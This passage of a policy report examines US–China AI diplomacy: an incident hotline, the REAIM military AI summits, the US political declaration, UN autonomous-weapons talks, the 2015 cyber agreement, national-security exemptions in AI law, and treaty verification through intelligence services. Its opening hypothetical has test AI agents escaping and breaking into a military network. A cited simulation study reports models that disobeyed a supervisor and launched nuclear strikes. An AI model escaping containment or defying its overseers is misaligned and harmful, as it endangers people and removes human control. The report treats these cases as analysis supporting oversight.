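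Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and some escape and break into a network that manages fuel at a Chinese air base. The company notices after three hours. By then the PLA's Cyberspace Force may have traced the traffic to American addresses and reported an attack to the Central Military Commission. Washington would need to reach the commission quickly and be believed.

It could use one of two existing relationships.

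- Bessent's staff could call He Lifeng's. They know each other from the trade talks, and a vice premier can reach Xi. But the warning would arrive in the civilian government, and someone there would have to carry it across to the military in the middle of the night.
- Karras's office could call Wang Wei's. The warning would then arrive inside the Central Military Commission's own organization. But Beijing has cut off military contacts before, and the two sides made little use of their military hotline after they agreed to restore it in 2023. A denial from the Pentagon, which has its own cyber units, is also exactly what China would expect to hear during a real attack.

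Washington would do best to send the same message through both channels, with trade officials conveying the president's assurance and officers telling the network's defenders what to look for. The message could follow the format Qi Haotian had proposed for reporting incidents. The Americans could add a detail the Chinese could check, such as the exact minute the company would shut the agents down. Chinese defenders could then see in their own records whether the traffic stopped at that minute. A real attacker could stop then too, but would be giving up a way into a military network.

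A warning in the other direction might meet more suspicion. If a Chinese company's agents entered a Pentagon network, He's staff would presumably call Bessent's. The message would then have a shorter route, because the Treasury and the Pentagon both report to the president. But Bessent told CNBC in the same interview that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". Someone who believes this would be hard to persuade that the intrusion was an accident.

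The channel would be least useful if the agents belonged to a military cyber unit and went further than their operators intended. The government would probably say nothing or blame a company, because to explain the accident it would have to admit that the unit was operating against the other country.

Trade disputes could also interrupt the channel because it grew out of the trade talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The trade truce comes up for renewal in January. Beijing suspended the military talks in 2022, and it could suspend an AI channel over a chip rule. The governments could reduce this risk by putting the channel under its own agreement.

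### How far the agreement reaches

Bessent's rule explicitly mentions military use, which no IDAIS statement does, and it applies to more than nuclear weapons. It does not mention intelligence services. An agency that used AI to choose whom to spy on could argue that this was not a military decision, even if an army later acted on the result. The published wording on the incident channel refers to "AI incidents" in general, without explicitly including or excluding military ones.

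The rule is a weaker commitment than the Lima sentence. The two presidents can order their armed forces to follow it, but a minister's description of it on television is not an order. China has published no instruction for PLA commanders to keep a person involved in particular decisions.

Neither military has announced a change in practice because of the agreement. Frudd reports that on 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The new command could still require a person to approve each attack, so the plan does not contradict Bessent. But the command will be under pressure to work fast, and human approval takes time. Liao says the PLA also wants AI for speed, so that it can act before its opponents do.

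American law may limit military AI more than the agreement does. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, they would bind the Pentagon whether or not China kept to the agreement, and officials could not quietly drop them after the next election.

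Like the Lima sentence, the rule would be hard to verify, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel is easier to check, because each side could send a test message at an unannounced hour and time the reply.

Most of these gaps could be on the agenda of the next AI dialogue, which the two governments set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Trump and Xi were then due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. As of 25 November, neither meeting had taken place. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Without a treaty, the presidents could still show that they meant what Bessent reported by publishing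 the same sentence in both languages, as their governments did in 2024, and defining "major".

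## The military AI summits that defense ministries attend

The Dutch and South Korean defense ministries helped organize the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, and published a text on military use of AI each time. REAIM is a useful comparison because most of the dialogues described so far left defense ministries out. Over the same period, the United States promoted its own declaration on military AI, and diplomats discussed the subject at the United Nations.

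### Who came and who endorsed

About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the summit in The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). In Seoul, the South Korean defense minister gave a keynote speech to representatives of more than 90 states, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Radha Plumb, took part, according to a photo caption in Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. China also sent government representatives, but it is unclear whether any came from the PLA.

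| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Countries present | More than 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing | 57 to more than 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

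The sources disagree about who signed the text in The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states, while the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Waldersee (2026) wrote in a Reuters report from A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that China had stayed out of both earlier texts. This is probably mistaken, because Reuters' report from the time of the summit, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, listed China among the signatories in The Hague, as does Just Security.

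Delegates in A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Support fell as the texts became more specific, but relations between the main powers also worsened over those three years, so the wording alone may not explain the decline.

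### From general principles to a list of tasks

Most of the 25 points in the REAIM (2023) Call to Action are acknowledgments. The endorsers recognized that adopting AI too slowly could put an armed force at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. Their firmest promise was to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. They also invited states to write national strategies for military AI.

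The Blueprint, from REAIM (2024), was more specific. It called for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, programs that advise commanders, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It encouraged countries to develop legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful. Its endorsers also agreed that none of this should hamper AI research or experiments, which would reassure defense ministries.

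By 2026 the endorsers were describing tasks that ministry staff could carry out. Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026), calls for training before operators use a system, tests tied to a defined use, legal reviews, auditable records, and incident reports. It encourages each country to name a contact inside the relevant departments, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and proposes voluntary confidence-building measures, including joint tabletop exercises, visits, exchanges of legal review methods, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

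Suppose an army buys a drone that recognizes tanks. Engineers test it over open desert, and army lawyers approve it for use there. A year later a commander wants to fly it over farmland, where a combine harvester may look like a tank from above. Because the desert tests do not cover farmland, an army following the Pathways would test the drone again, and its lawyers would have a reason to reopen their review. A scientist outside the army could predict this problem but would probably not know about the move.

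### The nuclear clause that came and went

The 61 states that endorsed the Seoul text called for human control over nuclear decisions in the same broad terms as the earlier American, British and French pledge. The United States had dropped that pledge from its own declaration.

AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. This was probably the refusal that a reporter mentioned to Jake Sullivan in Lima. Beijing had refused a clause that covered warning systems and communications as well as the launch decision. Two months later it accepted a sentence about the decision alone. Its refusal in Seoul is therefore weak evidence that it had rejected human control of the launch decision itself. Beijing may also have objected to other parts of the Blueprint, or to the forum.

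The Pathways to Action from A Coruña dropped the clause and do not mention nuclear weapons, although a commission of experts that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use them. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. As evidence, it notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

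That can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had endorsed the clause in Seoul. If the drafters left it out to attract the largest nuclear powers, they failed. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Britain, France and Pakistan among its endorsers, but not the United States, Russia, China or India.

### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague and published a revised version that November. The best guide to the declaration is Steene and Jenks's commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Shawn Steene, who advised the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advised the US Army on the law of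 war.

Endorsing states promise ten measures, including legal reviews, training, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Senior officials are to oversee the development and deployment of AI whose use could have serious consequences. Steene and Jenks compare this oversight with the reviews that a Pentagon directive already required for autonomous weapons before development and before fielding.

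Some of the declaration's wording reflects the knowledge of people inside defense ministries. Governments promise to minimize "unintended" bias because an armed force may want some bias. For example, a force with too few air defense officers might set its promotion software to favor them. According to Steene and Jenks, the declaration applies to payroll and recruitment software and to systems that collect and combine intelligence data, as well as to weapons.

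The same expertise limited what outsiders could learn. The declaration requires that defense personnel be able to audit how engineers built a system, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means a country's own personnel, so foreign inspectors get no access. The endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each government decides what is appropriate.

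By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, and the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries to plan three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China had not endorsed it as of November 2023. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still convenes the group.

### Military AI at the United Nations

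The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, which brought the subject to states that had not attended their summits. The December 2025 resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The mandate called for a factual summary, not an agreement. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could become a single permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

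Over the next two days, UNIDIR held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in the same city. Military representatives attended alongside diplomats, companies and researchers, according to UNIDIR. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and David Edelman discussed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue together on stage, so its work reached some serving military people. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, also spoke.

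Edelman heard people in the hallways calling for an IAEA for AI. In the Brookings podcast recorded at the conference, he called the idea powerful but doubted that international organizations could keep up with a technology that already moves too fast for national governments. He also pointed out that private companies invented much of AI, so states don't have the monopoly on it that they have on nuclear weapons.

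The UN talks closest to a binding limit on military AI concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed in Geneva to work toward rules by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any one member can block a decision, so the text leaves open whether the rules will be legally enforceable. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result mainly to Russia.

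The vague outcome came within a day of Bessent's televised announcement that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in major military actions. Washington was evidently less willing to accept that principle in a treaty.

### What the defense ministries added

The REAIM texts and the American declaration refer explicitly to military AI throughout. They cover operator fatigue, rules of engagement, weapons reviews and audits, and are addressed to the institutions that would do the work. The presence of defense ministries probably explains much of this detail, and Steene's role confirms it for the American declaration. But retired officers and other experts wrote equally detailed advice on testing in the talks that included Jack Shanahan. Serving officials can also answer for a ministry and become the contacts that countries are asked to name in the Pathways.

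Governments endorsed all these texts as political statements, not treaties. The Pathways to Action also uses many noncommittal verbs, such as "encourage" and "consider", and its endorsers promise to share information only "where consistent with national security".

There is little evidence that military practice has changed. The United States could endorse its own declaration without changing much, because the Pentagon already had several of the rules. The declaration may have mattered more to smaller countries with no policy on military AI, which could copy the ten measures into their own regulations. It is unclear whether any country has done so, or has canceled or delayed a weapon because of a REAIM text.

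None of the texts provides for outside verification. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". If two rival air forces are each considering letting software approve strikes, each has a reason to do so, because a force that keeps a slow human check falls behind one that automates. Yet both might be safer if neither automated. A joint declaration changes little, because neither can see whether the other is keeping to it.

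Companies at the summits had their own commercial reasons to speed up military AI. Korean firms exhibited military AI in the lobby of the Seoul summit's hotel, and South Korea's foreign ministry said the event helped them promote their products.

### Could AI researchers lead instead?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not ready for AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in preparing it. They cite simulations in which five commercial language models acted as the leaders of imaginary nations facing cyberattacks and invasions. All five showed some escalation, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear action. They also cite a later study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Because these were simulations, and companies have since replaced the models, the results do not show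 how a system in service would behave. But they give commanders a reason to test for such behavior before fielding one.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", because countries are still working out how to use AI in national security. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures and research on how several countries could jointly inspect military AI. Researchers could do part of this work without any ministry's permission.

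| Proposal | What researchers can do alone | What needs a defense ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Study escalation | Test models on the market | Test the version an armed force uses |
| Define dangerous capabilities | Publish definitions and tests | Accept them as limits |
| Exchange information about military AI | Suggest what would be useful | Release it |
| Inspect weights, code, training data and logs | Design methods that expose few secrets | Hand over the material |
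| Monitor the computing behind military AI | Build meters that resist tampering | Say which computing is military and admit the meters |
| Build communities of experts across borders | Meet and publish | Let serving officers take part |

The computing proposal depends on the ministries. Fujimoto and Benz would monitor only military computing, because limits on all AI could harm innovation and privacy. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to danger in military systems than in general ones, and they want researchers to test this. Suppose a company owns 50,000 AI chips and rents 5,000 of them to an air force. Monitors would cover only those 5,000. The air force could hide a project by having a contractor train the model on the other 45,000 as a commercial product and then taking delivery of the finished copy. Monitoring all large computing, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose,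 would close this gap but bring back the objections from civilian companies.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the strongest evidence against their plan. Negotiators have failed for decades to agree on how to verify the ban on biological weapons, because research capabilities have spread, the same techniques can be used for medicine and war, and both companies and governments are involved. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still. They also note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. That is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make a ministry more likely to open its systems.

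The summits offer defense ministries one selfish reason to cooperate. Each country might insist that its rivals keep people in charge of their weapons, because it would have more to fear from a fully autonomous enemy force than from one commanded by officers. A general could accept that argument without trusting the other side. He would still want proof that the officers were in charge, and the other side's defense ministry would have to let him see it.

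## Intelligence uses: the 2015 cyber agreement and the exemptions in AI law

No cross-border AI dialogue has publicly made intelligence uses one of its subjects, though participants may have raised them in private. The IDAIS scientists discussed hackers outside government, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams mostly discussed weapons. Scott Bessent did not mention spying when he set out his plans for the official US–China dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American declaration on military AI comes closest, because it covers systems that armed forces use to collect and combine intelligence data, but it leaves out civilian agencies such as the CIA.

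Governments have reason to avoid discussing intelligence uses of AI, because they spy on each other, expect to continue, and rarely admit what their services do. But in 2015 the United States and China agreed to limit one kind of cyber espionage. That agreement is the best available test of whether security officials need to help negotiate a deal that affects intelligence work.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

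On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not carry out or "knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The wording appears in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American cybersecurity company FireEye of Chinese hacking before and after the agreement.

American officials had long accused China of stealing companies' secrets for the benefit of Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with such theft, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. By September 2015 newspapers reported that the White House was considering sanctions. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State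 Visit*.

Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington the week before. Meng ran the Communist Party commission that oversees China's police, courts and Ministry of State Security. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) describes his meetings from 9 to 12 September. He met FBI director James Comey at FBI headquarters and national security adviser Susan Rice at the White House. His host, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, brought members of the Chinese delegation together with people from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Meng also met Secretary of State John Kerry, according to The Diplomat (2015).

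Security officials were therefore central to the preparations. But the White House mentioned nobody from the Pentagon, except possibly officials from its intelligence agencies. It did not name the other Chinese delegates, and Meng's commission did not command the PLA, whose officers the United States had charged.

The promise covered theft for companies' competitive advantage, but not spying on governments. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers had copied records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which kept federal employees' background checks. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said that Americans had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. The September agreement would not have barred a similar theft. American agencies also collect foreign governments' secrets, as Edward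 Snowden's leaks had shown in 2013, so the US government had little desire to ban the practice.

Whether a break-in violated the agreement thus depended on its purpose, which outsiders can seldom see. Suppose hackers working for a Chinese ministry copy an American company's navigation software. Giving it to the navy would be ordinary espionage, but giving it to a Chinese manufacturer to sell would break the agreement. The American company would find the same traces on its network either way. FireEye often saw such thefts and found them hard to classify without knowing who ended up using the data.

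A stolen AI model would be just as hard to classify. An intelligence service could copy one to learn what a rival's hackers might do with it, then pass the copy to a company that wanted to catch up.

### Whether the agreement reduced hacking

FireEye studied 72 groups of hackers that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

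The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, and most of it came too early for the agreement to explain. FireEye also saw a dip just before Xi's visit, and China may have arranged that dip to avoid bad publicity. The company concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years.

| Explanation | When it happened | How well it fits a decline from mid-2014 |
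|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of a PLA hacking unit | February 2013 | Poorly on its own, since activity was still high 14 months later |
| Xi's crackdown on officials who used state resources for themselves | From 2012 | Possible, but too gradual to test by date |
| Criminal charges against five PLA officers | May 2014 | Closely |
| Threat of US sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late to start the decline, but may explain the agreement |
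| The Obama–Xi agreement | September 2015 | Too late to start the decline, but may have kept hacking low |
| Reorganization of the PLA's cyber forces | December 2015 | Too late, unless preparations had already changed the hackers' work |

John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, attributed the decline to the criminal charges, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. He had an interest in crediting his own department, but the dates support him. Several of these causes probably worked together.

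The size of the fall in break-ins is also uncertain. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, so it would have missed hackers who hid better or chose other victims. Its chart also shows the break-ins active in each month, not new ones. According to Lawfare, the chart showed 60 to 70 a month in 2014. Five such months would total at least 300, more than the 262 break-ins in the whole study, so FireEye must have counted many of them in more than one month. Some of the decline could therefore mean that companies were removing intruders sooner.

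Hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye did not see them steal anything.

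### Charges of violation, and who needed to be in the room

The Justice Department later brought cases that tested the promise. In November 2017 it announced charges against three Chinese men and alleged that one of them had stolen trade secrets about satellite positioning from the American company Trimble in January 2016, four months after the agreement. But prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the theft, and the promise covered only theft that either government conducted or knowingly supported.

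In December 2018, the US Justice Department made a more direct accusation. It charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the allegations.

This suggests that including security chiefs in talks does not ensure compliance. The Ministry of State Security, which American prosecutors accused of breaking the deal, was under the commission that Meng led. The earlier decline also occurred even though the PLA was not on the published list. Xi commanded the PLA and could have ordered it to stop hacking companies without sending a general to Washington.

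Security officials were more useful after the 2015 agreement than before it. The United States and China agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Police and intelligence officials had to supply the evidence, because a foreign ministry could pass on complaints but could not trace a break-in. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue between ministers. By December 2016 it had met three times, with China's State Councilor Guo Shengkun, the US attorney general and the homeland security secretary as co-chairs, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). After the third session, US National Security Advisor Susan Rice met Guo to press him on the commitments.

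The 2015 case therefore suggests that leaders can promise a limit on intelligence work without their intelligence services taking part in the talks, especially under the threat of sanctions. It doesn't show that the services will obey the limit, and leaders still need them to define it, investigate breaches and answer accusations.

### Why AI laws exempt intelligence services

Civilian bodies have written both binding rules and voluntary principles on AI, and governments have exempted their intelligence services from the most important ones. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption applies to any type of organization, so it can cover private contractors. The article also protects member states' powers over national security.

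Suppose a company sells the police and an intelligence service the same program for finding faces in video. The Act applies when the police use it to look for a burglar, but not when the intelligence service uses it only to follow a suspected foreign agent. The company still has to meet the Act's requirements, because it doesn't sell the program exclusively for national security.

The word "exclusively" therefore gives the Act some indirect influence. The Act also imposes separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including tests for the most powerful ones. An agency that buys such a model benefits from those tests, but the Act does not require an agency to test a model it trains for its own use.

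European governments insisted on the exemption partly because they had never given the EU power over national security. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves it to each member state alone. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only AI for military purposes. The governments added national security when they agreed on their own version in December 2022.

Governments also had a more practical reason to want an explicit exemption from the AI Act. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies when a government orders companies to keep or hand over telephone and internet data, even if the government cites national security. Without an exemption, a court might have applied the Act to some intelligence work too. Governments also worried that the Act's duties to document and register systems could reveal their methods.

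The Council of Europe, a separate organization that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Non-members, including the United States, helped to negotiate it. Article 3 contains two exclusions that concern security and defense:

- Countries "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests".
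- "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the treaty altogether.

The treaty's exclusion for defense follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which kept national defense out of its work. The drafters chose to exclude national security as well, and they did so broadly. An activity need only be "related to" national security, whereas the EU exemption requires that the system serve no other purpose. A country may still apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

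The treaty still requires exempt activities to respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. This requirement can matter in Europe, where people can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorized it. The requirement has less force against the United States, which does not accept the court's jurisdiction.

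Intelligence services did not have to attend the talks to get these exclusions, because their governments negotiated for them. Any government that disliked the result could refuse to sign the treaty or vote against the law, so diplomats who wanted signatures had to accept rules that do not restrict most spying. The IDAIS scientists were not asking any government to sign, so they could leave national security exemptions out of their red lines.

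### Spies as treaty inspectors

A treaty that limited frontier AI would need intelligence services for a different reason. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

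The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the calculations that set a model's internal values. Runs above 10²² would need inspectors' approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored building. The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council.

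Satellites could find the largest secret data centers, but not the smaller ones. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives these times for reaching the ban:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites | Other useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Electricity records, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | The same, and watching the black market |
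| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market |

Intelligence agencies already do much of this work, such as reading satellite images, following smugglers and recruiting people with secrets. Under Article X of the draft, countries would check on each other with their own "intelligence community resources", and the United States and China would each run a separate effort. Scher and colleagues chose not to give the treaty's central body its own intelligence service, which they say would be unprecedented. The International Atomic Energy Agency has similarly used intelligence from governments about Iran's secret uranium enrichment and North Korea's plutonium.

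Suppose China hid 1,000 chips at an air base. They would draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, which might not stand out at a large base. If American intelligence discovered them on the day training began and Washington asked for an explanation, the draft would give Beijing five days to provide one. An inspection would then need the consensus of the governing council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so China could block it. If China agreed, it would have another 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and by then the run would be half finished. With 10,000 chips, the run would end before the 36-hour deadline for Beijing to acknowledge the question.

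American intelligence would therefore have to find the chips before anyone used them. That requires a reliable count, so the draft advises governments to gather intelligence on each other's chips before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If American analysts believed that China had 300,000 smuggled chips and China declared 250,000, the gap could come from an error in the estimate, or the other 50,000 chips could be in a secret data center able to break the ban in under six hours.

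### Problems with relying on the services

The draft would make it difficult for intelligence agencies to protect their sources. The central body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If the CIA told it about a hidden site near Chengdu, China's security services would also get the tip and could start looking for the informant. The CIA would therefore have good reason to tell only the president, who could then accuse China, but without evidence that other countries could check.

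The draft would also protect some kinds of spying, because countries would promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the arms control term for satellites and other remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues include cyber operations in their definition, subject to international law. An American hacker who entered a Chinese data center to count its chips might claim this protection, but he could also copy the models he found there. As with the 2015 agreement, the Chinese would have to guess his purpose from the same traces on their network.

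The services would also be subject to the system they inspected. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may refuse monitoring of their own data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites but still want proof that the sites weren't being used for banned work. They concede that unequal checks could make the treaty look unfair. An exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act would be worse, because a country would be most likely to cheat in a place like a secret government laboratory.

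### When to bring the services in

These problems add to the reasons for leaving intelligence officials out of scientists' early talks. Scher and colleagues also propose a modest first stage, in which the two presidents would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Their security officials could discuss the promise beforehand, as Obama's and Xi's did before the 2015 agreement.

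Yet even this first stage would restrict operations that intelligence and military cyber units might be planning, so the services should at least advise their leaders before the leaders sign. The services also need time to count chips, and there will be more to find with each month of delay. If a government consults them only after its diplomats have finished a treaty, it might learn that nobody can verify compliance.

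The United States now has an official who could connect the two kinds of work. In October 2026, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House group on AI that also includes the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump described the group's work as dealing with American companies and the public, and did not mention talks with China. Clayton's agencies would be essential to checking whether China had honored a pause in AI development, but he told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause was a good strategy.
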